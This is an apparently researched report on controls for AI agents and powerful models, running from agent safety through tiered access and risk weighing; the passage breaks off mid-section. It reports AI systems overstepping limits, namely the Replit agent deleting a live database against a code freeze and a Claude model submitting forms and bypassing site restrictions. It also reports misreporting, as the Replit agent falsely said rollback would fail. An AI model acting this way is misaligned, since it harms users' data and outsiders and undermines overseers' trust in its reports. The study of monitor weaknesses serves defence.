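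## Software agents that can act on real systems

A companion chatbot can do harm only through what it writes to its user. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a payment service or a company's database, so its output can change things outside the conversation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

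Companies already use agents to write and run code, process documents, arrange travel and answer customers. An agent can mistakenly delete a file, pay the wrong account or message a customer, and may then take twenty more steps before anyone notices.

### Reversibility and reach

The two features of the context that matter most for an agent are reversibility and reach. Reversibility is whether somebody can undo an action, and how much effort or money that would take. Reach is everything the agent can read, change or contact.

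Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses a severity scale described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The same model could do all three, depending on where the user runs it and what it can access.

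Before launch, a deployer can list an agent's permissions to see what it could affect. Its error rate is much harder to estimate, because agents can fail when wording changes slightly or lose track of a long task, and researchers still struggle to measure this unreliability. It therefore makes sense to assess what harm the agent could do before estimating how often it will fail.

### The Replit database deletion

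Replit lets people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database anyway.

Lemkin relied on written instructions. Besides the freeze, the agent had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). No technical control enforced either instruction.

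Software teams normally keep their production database, which holds the live data, separate from a development database, where they can experiment and break things. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said this should never be possible. The agent therefore had access to the live data, and its instructions were the only safeguard.

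The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but in a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback covered database changes, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad said the company had backups. The backups worked, but the agent's answer could easily have led Lemkin to give up on them. A deployer should have a way to restore data that staff have practised and that doesn't involve asking the agent.

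The agent also output a claim that it had "panicked", which many news reports repeated. The claim is weak evidence of what went wrong, since the agent had just given a false account of the rollback.

Masad offered Lemkin a refund, and Replit changed the product in ways that do not rely on the agent following instructions. It began separating development and production databases automatically, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes without the agent being able to make them.

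Separation has a limit, because someone eventually has to move the finished changes into production, where a bad change can still do damage. The user still needs a check at that point and a way to undo the changes.

### Four controls compared

The Replit case involved three of the four main controls on agents. The fourth is the approval prompt, where the software pauses for a person's approval before it carries out a step.

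| Control | What it depends on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model following them every time | Any step where the model misreads or ignores them |
| Approval prompts | A person who is paying attention and understands the command | Dangerous commands that look routine |
| Limited permissions and a separate test environment | Someone setting the boundary correctly | Harm inside the boundary |
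| Backups that allow reversal | Recent copies that the agent can't delete | Payments, messages and leaks |

Instructions take little effort to write and can express things that permissions can't, such as "don't offer a discount to someone who is only asking a question", but they are unreliable. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in 2025 in which an agent made up a 93-person contact list. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Instructions are therefore a reasonable way to guide an agent's ordinary work, but a poor way to protect anything whose loss would seriously harm a company.

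Permission limits work only if someone has set them up properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found several misconfigured test environments, and that models had used the mistakes. The review found no resulting compromise of outside systems. Permissions can also fail when a company runs several agents. An agent without payroll access may send a request to one that has it, and the second may treat the request as authorised. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every sensitive action instead of once at the start of a task.

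Backups help only if people notice the error soon enough. Suppose an agent changes 200 prices by mistake and nobody spots it for a month. Restoring last month's database would correct the prices, but it would also erase a month of orders, so staff would have to repair the prices one by one.

Designers can make some actions reversible that otherwise would not be. Software can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep deleted records for 30 days, or queue payments until the end of the day. This gives people time to cancel a mistake without approving every step in advance. However, a delay is useful only if someone checks the queue, and it may be unacceptable for an agent that must respond quickly to an outage.

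### What approval rates show

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command or file change. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to an earlier Anthropic figure discussed in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August 2026, the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. If 10 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, for example, a user who rejected only those 10 would approve 99.9% of the total. Judging approval as a safeguard requires knowing whether users reject the dangerous commands.

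Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The researchers also gave the commands to "auto mode", an automated check that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89%. The published totals imply the following overlap:

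| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Combining the automated check with a prompt to a person at every step would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding the prompts would have helped very little.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automation bias may be part of the reason, as it is with radiologists, but boredom probably matters too. Many users have stopped reviewing commands altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

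The study has some weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if agents run for longer without interruption. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not destroy anything of theirs, so developers protecting their own database might do better. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the study's result, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The article also doesn't report how often the check blocks safe commands, which developers would need to know to judge how much it would disrupt their work.

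Still, the gap is so large that approval prompts for every step look like a weak safeguard even if real developers are three times as careful as the testers. Suppose an agent proposes one dangerous command a month. At the study's rates, a user would approve about ten a year, while the automated check would let through one or two. Those one or two could destroy a company's data, so the company would still need limited permissions and backups.

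Automated checks may also make the same mistakes as the agent if both use similar models. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that they read the plans, but many of the rejections are presumably about taste or cost, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger people catch. A deployer could ask for approval of the plan, and again before the few steps that nobody can undo. Asking less often is unlikely to be enough, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even at the beginning. The prompt should also describe the consequence, such as deleting 12,000 customer records from the live database, instead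 of only showing the code.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. This may be consistent with its results, because examining one important change differs from clicking through a hundred prompts in the middle of a project. But the experiment didn't test such careful review, so we don't know how much better it is.

### When other organisations' agents are involved

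In the cases so far, the deployer has controlled everything the agent touches. This changes when agents from different organisations deal with each other. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, divide deployments into three tiers according to how much governance the agents share, in an August 2026 report for the Australian government.

In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. An insurer might have one agent that reads claims, another that checks them against the policy and a third that drafts the decision. The insurer can use every control discussed above. It can set each agent's permissions, make the agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text, record the whole chain of actions and test the complete system before launch. If something goes wrong, it can shut down all three agents and restore its own records.

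In the second tier, several organisations share a set of rules. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might negotiate with suppliers' agents on a marketplace. The retailer can limit what its own agent spends, but it can't change a supplier's permissions, read all of the supplier's logs or switch off the supplier's agent. It also can't test the whole system without the others' help. If its agent orders 5,000 chairs instead of 50, restoring the retailer's database from a backup won't cancel the order. The marketplace's rules determine whether the retailer can cancel, so it should check them before connecting an agent.

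In the third tier, agents deal with unknown parties on the open internet. If the retailer sends its agent to find chairs anywhere online and it deals with an unknown seller's agent, no marketplace can vouch for the seller, demand its records or enforce a refund. The retailer has only its own controls: a spending limit, a restricted set of sites, checks on the seller's identity and a person who confirms the purchase. Voluntary standards and public systems for identifying agents could help, but no single deployer can create them.

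A customer service agent can move up a tier without the company noticing. The company may think of it as a first-tier system that talks to people, but a customer could send their own agent to argue for a refund. The company has not agreed on any rules with that agent's owner, and a control that assumes a human customer, such as expecting people to give up after a few refusals, may stop working.

The tiers describe who has the power to act, but they don't measure how dangerous a system is. An insurer's internal agents could wrongly reject thousands of claims, while an agent that only reads public web pages might do little harm. A deployer therefore has to consider both the tier and the stakes.

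### Anthropic's tests on live websites

An agent on the open internet can also affect people who never chose to deal with one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude took actions it should not have on real websites and servers, including submitting sensitive forms and getting past restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

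In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

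Anthropic said that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and that it considered them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Its assessment is hard to check because the company left out the names of the organisations and some details, partly for a good reason, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

A false tip that an AI model sent to Philadelphia police during a test shows why it matters which systems an agent can reach, even though the tip was harmless. Anthropic could not restore the police's inbox from its own backup, and the police had no way to know that the tip came from a test. Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). If detectives had followed it up, they would have spent time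 on a false lead, and the victim's family might have heard about it.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a much stronger control than telling the model again not to submit forms, because a test on a copy of a website can't send anything to the police. It probably makes the tests less realistic, since a copy lacks the variety of the real internet, and some failures may then appear only after release. Suspending access still seems right for a test with random web pages, because the people running those websites got nothing from the test and couldn't refuse.

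### What tight limits cost

The same control would make many agents useless. A travel agent that can't reach airlines' websites can't book a flight, and a coding agent that can't run code can't check its own work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that constant requests for approval keep a user from starting a large task and walking away. Isolated environments avoid the interruptions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability.

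Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The figure may exaggerate the benefit, since the keenest users may have switched first and more code isn't always better code. Still, tight limits do slow work, and they can be less safe than looser ones if they lead people to turn the checks off. According to Anthropic, engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, were so tired of the prompts that they were moving towards turning off the checks entirely.

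### Settings that justify looser limits

In January 2026, a Singapore government agency released guidance on this choice for organisations that deploy agents, which the Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the framework was updated in May. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

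The order of the first two parts is sensible, because limiting an agent's reach first leaves the people accountable for it with fewer dangerous actions to watch. A deployer that starts by appointing a reviewer and leaves the permissions broad may end up with someone who approves 97% of actions and takes the blame when something goes wrong.

Reid and colleagues suggest that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while a person reviews actions that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or directed outside the organisation, and those where the system's confidence is low. They also recommend limiting reviewers' workload and inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers miss most of these errors, the deployer needs a different control.

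An agent coding on a separate copy of a project is probably the clearest case for loose limits. It can't touch live data, earlier versions are easy to restore, and automated tests catch many mistakes. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, lets agents run research overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Having engineers approve each step would add little, because the result matters more than how the agent reached it. The case for loose limits no longer applies if the agent also has passwords for the live system.

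When a job requires access to real systems, a deployer can often limit the possible harm instead of forbidding the action. Suppose an agent may pay known suppliers up to £50 at a time and £500 a day. If staff check the payments every morning, the company can lose at most £500 between checks, or £1,500 if nobody checks from Friday to Monday. Many companies would accept that risk to avoid approving each invoice. A daily limit works less well for messages and personal data, because a single email with the wrong attachment can expose every customer's data. An agent that handles customer records should therefore have access to only one customer's file at a time, and should need a person's approval to send files to new addresses.

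## One AI model released under two sets of safeguards

A company that runs its own agent can decide which systems the agent may reach, but one that sells access to a model has less control because it usually doesn't know who its users are or what they want. A request to find a vulnerability in server software could come from the engineer who has to fix it or from somebody planning to break in, and the same answer would help both.

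On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it.

### What Fable blocks

When the safeguards flag a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, though developers who build their own products on Fable have to set this up themselves. A student whose harmless request is flagged by mistake may therefore get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

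The safeguards seem to have little effect on most other scientific work. A table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of research tasks, and the gap comes from tasks where the safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity and protein design, the table gives only Mythos's scores, so it doesn't show how much capability the safeguards withhold from Fable's users.

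Anthropic has already loosened Fable's biology safeguards once. When it launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it said that safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. In August it cut the biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic said that month that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries, so the change probably helped students and curious readers more than working biologists.

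### Who can use Mythos

Security teams apply through a scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
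| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity check and a description of the work | Also proof of skill, such as an accreditation or a test report | Also authority to test such systems |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other uses. Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a bank's security team would still face the biology safeguards. Life sciences researchers apply to a separate scheme.

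Checking applicants can't prevent all misuse, because someone may steal an approved account or an employee may misuse one. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to have protections such as secure logins and, for the two higher tiers, background checks, though it largely relies on organisations to attest that they have them. It also stores prompts and answers from both Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

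### Which thresholds the model reached

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons, and the higher CB-2, which concerns new ones. A model would reach CB-2 if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the very rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, put that model above CB-1 but below CB-2. Anthropic decided that 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

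*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the tests behind this decision. Teams used the model in two scenarios, one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new an idea was.

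These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time but still has poor scientific judgement. The participants' estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with an unaided group, because participants can only guess how they would have done without the model.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the model probably remains below CB-2. He doubts that these tests would detect a sudden jump in advance, and asks what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. Amsterdam's welfare project had a similar weakness, because the city didn't decide beforehand how much bias would make it stop the project. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic should have judged the model to have crossed a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The research group METR had estimated that AI was making such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

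### One version for everyone

Anthropic could have given all its customers the same version. Then customers wouldn't have to send in a passport, and no company would decide who counts as a defender. But it is hard to choose one level of safeguards for everyone. Strict safeguards would stop a hospital's security team from checking whether a flaw in its own network is real, while loose ones would give an extortion gang the same help. A single version makes most sense when the worst misuse would do limited damage, or when honest users rarely need what the safeguards block.

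### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to weaken the dangerous capability itself by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

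Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so the model the company released was still much better at hacking than its last one. A likely reason is that breaking into software requires many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot couldn't remove those skills without ruining the product.

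Removal may work better for narrow knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, but it would also make the model less useful to the people who study that pathogen. Anthropic can switch off a safeguard for an approved laboratory, but doing so wouldn't give the laboratory access to knowledge the model never learned.

### What publishing the weights rules out

Removal has an advantage over a filter because it stays with the model when somebody copies it. This matters for Kimi because Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on 4 November. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without Moonshot.

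| Control | Model on the company's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | The company does it | The user can leave it out |
| Checking who the user is | Possible | Impossible once copies circulate |
| Monitoring for misuse | Possible | The company can't see private use |
| Fixing a fault | One update reaches everyone | Old copies stay in use |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |
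| Removing material from training | Lasts | Lasts until a user trains the model on that material |

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, amid US government restrictions, and later restored it. Moonshot could not now suspend access to Kimi. Some protection remains outside the company, such as criminal law, faster repair of software flaws, and checks by firms that make DNA to order, but Moonshot has given up most of its own controls.

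The June suspension is also an argument for open weights. A security team that relied on Fable suddenly lost it, while a team running an open model on its own computers would have been unaffected. Open models let people keep sensitive data in-house and let researchers outside the company study how the model works. These are good reasons to publish the weights of a model that could not do much harm. A company with a more dangerous model could run it on its own servers first and publish the weights later if it found little misuse. Moonshot waited 12 days, which is too short to learn much about rare misuse.

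### Keeping the model inside the company

A company can also decide not to sell the model at all. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. A delay like this lets defenders repair flaws before attackers have similar tools, but everyone else goes without the model in the meantime.

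Limiting the model to internal use prevents strangers from misusing it but does little about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines internal use as a source of catastrophic harm from misaligned models and considers such harm from outside use unlikely by comparison. One reason may be that a developer's staff connect the model to especially valuable systems, including the code for its successors. Internal use can also affect outsiders. During one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

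A company can impose controls on its own staff that customers wouldn't accept. Anthropic's report describes monitoring of internal use, isolated environments, code reviews and a review before staff start using a new model. These controls could make internal use safer than a public release. But outsiders can't easily check whether the company follows them, and staff under pressure to finish the next model have a reason to relax them.

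### Why very rare harms are hard to weigh

Comparing these options would be easier if the harm they are meant to prevent were common. Researchers in Sweden could count missed cancers after two years, but pandemics are too rare for safeguards to be compared that way. A year without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety, because it would happen 99% of the time if the yearly chance of disaster were 1 in 100, and 99.99% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000. Those two risks would justify very different controls, but a year without a disaster barely helps to tell them apart.

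The UK government's toolkit gives every chance below 5% the same likelihood score, so a catastrophe with a 1 in 25 chance gets the same total risk score as one with a 1 in a million chance.

A control's drawbacks are much easier to see than its benefits. Suppose a biology filter flags 10,000 of a million sessions, and ten of the flagged users want to cause harm. Then 99.9% of the flags are wrong. If the company cuts the flags by 85%, about 8,500 honest users are no longer flagged and stop complaining. If two of the ten dangerous users also get through, the company may never find out. Anthropic may still have been right to loosen its filter in August, but no one can tell that from a fall in complaints.

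A company also can't make up for a catastrophe afterwards, the way a bank can refund a mistaken payment. Most of the victims would never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Some people therefore want to rule out any option with a realistic chance of mass death, and compare the drawbacks of only the remaining options. Critics answer that almost any useful technology could conceivably contribute to a disaster. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a realistic chance. For biology, that depends partly on how much a model helps someone who couldn't otherwise make a weapon.

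### How much models help beginners in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

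These percentages represent four people with AI and five without. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group would have needed about 13 finishers to show a statistically significant advantage. It did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

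The trial is much weaker evidence about Fable 5.2, which came out more than a year after it ended. Newer models may give better instructions and spot more of a beginner's mistakes, and beginners have probably become better at using AI. But some of the difficulty is careful manual work, and better text may not help much with that.

The danger that the trial tested also differs from CB-2. A model might be nearly useless to a beginner who can't keep cells alive, but save a skilled team weeks of reading and calculation. A company that based its safeguards only on the trial could miss the risk from experts, who are fewer but more likely to succeed.

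### Matching the testing to the risk

A new laboratory trial for every model would be slow and expensive, and version 5.2 came out only 69 days after version 5.1. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide how much testing a regulator may demand. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They judge safety tests by the three steps of the proportionality test, which Australia's privacy regulator applied to facial recognition in shops. A safety test is suitable if it is realistic, able to detect changes in performance, relevant to how the harm would happen, and scientifically sound. It is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information with less burden, which includes both the resources a test takes and how far it intrudes on the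 company. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information, given how dangerous the model appears to be.

A regulator would start with tests that need few resources and require harder ones only if the results were unclear or worrying. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval needs few resources because it gives the model the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it would succeed. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and takes more setup. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives the most reliable results, but appears to need the most resources.

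This approach would spare the makers of weak models a lot of needless work, but it would save less on a model like Mythos 5.2, which probably passes most of the cheap tests. Its developer would then have to rely on studies with human participants. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision that version 5.1 was below CB-2, noted that the decision depended heavily on such studies. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it knew of dated from May 2026. Better automated tests would help a company check each release quickly, but a study with people would still be needed to show whether the scores predict what people can do in a laboratory.

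In the balancing step, Mougan and colleagues would weigh a test's burden against the company's size and capacity. This is fair for burdens in general, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. They partly address this by giving great weight to continued testing until the evaluators are confident enough about the risk. They also accept that nobody yet has a good measure of how much information a test provides, so regulators will have to use judgement.

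### Whether vetting favours established institutions

Large, well-known organisations find it easier to prove they are trustworthy. A bank can point to its annual report and security certificates, while a talented researcher who works alone may have neither. If the bank gets the better tools, the gap between them grows. Anthropic also writes the rules, sells the product and judges the applications, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

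Anthropic's scheme partly addresses this. Individuals, including unpaid maintainers of open-source software, can apply for Defense Access with a government identity document and a description of their work. A small testing firm without the usual proof of skill can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and shows recent work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which could benefit projects that would never apply for access.

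These measures answer most of the objection for ordinary defensive work, but much less of it for the higher tiers. A testing firm founded six months ago can't get Red Team Access without an accreditation, a recent public credit for finding a software flaw or similar proof, however skilled its staff are, and an individual can't get it at all. Some exclusion is hard to avoid when the tier allows people to write attack tools. An independent appeals body would make the system fairer, because applicants could challenge a decision before somebody other than the seller.

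### Whether safeguards hold back defenders

*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the central dilemma, that the same tools help both defenders and attackers. To prove that a flaw is serious, a defender often has to show how someone could exploit it, and a filter can classify this as an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may block permitted work even for approved users.

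The reply is that most defenders don't need special access. Fable's users can still review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts, and those who need more should usually get a decision on Defense Access within two days. That wait is tolerable for planned work but not for a team that discovers an attack on Friday night, so an organisation that expects to need access should apply before an emergency. The longer wait for Red Team Access is harder to justify, because firms that test other people's systems can't do their main job with Fable in the meantime.

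The case for strict safeguards also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If Fable is far ahead of every open model, blocking a request may deny an attacker something they can't replace. Once an open model can do the same task, the attacker switches to it, while an honest engineer whose employer allows only Fable remains blocked. Anthropic could compare its safeguards with the best open models at each release and loosen those that now mostly inconvenience defenders. It should be slower to loosen safeguards for biology, where defenders may not be able to repair the damage with a software update.

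## How to choose between controls that all seem reasonable

Anthropic vets the organisations that want its less restricted model, Foodstuffs has two people check each face match, and the Swedish screening trial kept a radiologist on every scan. Each control is defensible in its own setting but might do little good in the other two. The strongest control for a deployer is the one that most reduces the harm that matters, after accounting for its cost and the burdens it creates. Past cases narrow the choice, and beyond them practitioners rely on a handful of methods, all of which can mislead.

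### The six deployments side by side

| Setting | Severity of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Can the person contest it? | Most vulnerable | Control relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Missed cancer | Rarely | No, she doesn't know | Women with long gaps between scans | A radiologist on every scan, two on the riskiest | More cancers found with 44% fewer readings |
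| Welfare checks (Amsterdam) | Needless investigation, or debt | Partly | Hardly, without reasons for the flag | Nearly all applicants | Bias tests, then a pilot | Bias returned and the city stopped |
| Shops (Foodstuffs) | Public accusation | Partly | Yes, but to the shop itself | Possibly Māori and Pacific shoppers | Two people check each match | Nine misidentified shoppers approached |
| Companion chatbots | Possibly death | No | Seldom | Children | Age checks, then closed or filtered chat | No public evidence either way |
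| Coding agents | Lost or leaked data | Losses yes, leaks no | Users can, outsiders often can't | Outsiders who never chose the agent | Approval prompts or an automated check | People refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the check blocked 89% |
| Powerful models | Possibly mass death | No | No | Everyone, users or not | Filters and vetted access | Too rare to measure |

In most of these settings, the person harmed by an error can do little about it, so controls that rely on complaints would have been easy to run but nearly useless.

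Human review worked much better in some settings than in others. Foodstuffs staff, who got about ten alerts a month in each store, caught nearly all the wrong ones, while Claude Code's testers faced one prompt after another and approved most of the dangerous commands. The two studies counted mistakes differently, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, readers can tell very little about how much protection a plan for "human review" offers unless it specifies how many cases each reviewer sees and what information they have.

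The evidence is also thinnest where the possible harm is worst, as with chatbots and powerful models, but the deployers had to choose anyway.

### Legal minimums first

The law rules out some options before any comparison starts. If it requires a person to make the final decision, a deployer can't use a cheaper appeals form instead. It can also prohibit a control, such as an age check that collects more personal data than necessary. In its risk toolkit, the UK government tells public bodies to consider at least human rights, equality, data protection and intellectual property law.

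Teams can easily get the law wrong, though. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large international company use a web tool to classify their own AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Another 67 used it unobserved. Participants struggled with the legal definitions and with working out what the Act covers, but plain explanations and worked examples helped.

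A team that understands the law correctly may add no controls beyond the legal requirements, even where the main duties don't apply yet, as with the EU's rules on hiring software.

### Expected harm

Once the unlawful options are gone, the most common way to compare the rest is by expected harm. A team multiplies likelihood by impact, as in the UK toolkit, but uses actual probabilities and amounts instead of scores from 1 to 5, and adds up the results for all the possible harms. It can then compare controls:

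net benefit of a control = expected harm it prevents − cost of running it

The method makes people state their assumptions and lets them compare a £40,000 control with a £4,000 one. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that an extreme harm with a tiny probability can come out as a minimal risk under this method.

The probability itself may depend on who does the estimating. Suppose a team tests 300 cases and finds no serious error. Three defensible estimates follow:

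- Going only by what the team observed, the probability is zero.
- If the team began by treating every error rate as equally likely, the estimate is 1 in 302, or 0.33%.
- If the team takes the upper end of a 95% confidence range, to be cautious, it is about 1%.

Depending on the interpretation, the same test result implies zero, 33, or about 100 serious errors over 10,000 decisions. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. This is good advice because a control that is better under all three is a much safer choice than one that is better only if the probability of a serious error is zero.

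Severity is even harder to measure. The European Commission has said that effects on fundamental rights can't be expressed in money, yet an EU court ordered the Commission to pay someone €400 for unlawfully transferring their personal data abroad. A deployer can rank harms from mild to grave instead of pricing them, but then it can't subtract the cost of a control from the harm the control prevents.

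### Worst-case caution

Some people deal with the blind spot by first asking how severe each harm could be, then estimating probabilities only for harms above a set severity threshold. A team that started with probability would discard rare harms before considering how severe they were. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act mostly puts severity first, since it bans some practices no matter how rarely they would hurt anyone.

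*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) takes a measure of severity from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Under this measure, severity depends on how many people the harm reaches, how grave it is for each, and whether anyone can put it right. A team can use it without assigning a monetary value to anything.

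A team can choose an overly cautious control if it considers the worst harm the AI system could cause but not the worst harm the control could cause. For example, a pharmacy worried about fatal drug interactions might hold every prescription its software flags until a pharmacist reaches the doctor. Over a holiday weekend, some patients would then go without insulin, which can kill them. The team may leave this danger out of its risk register because it is less vivid than a fatal drug interaction.

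### Weighted scoring

Many organisations score each option on several criteria, give the criteria weights, and add up the results. This lets a team include things that have no obvious price. In this invented example, a team gives two controls marks out of five:

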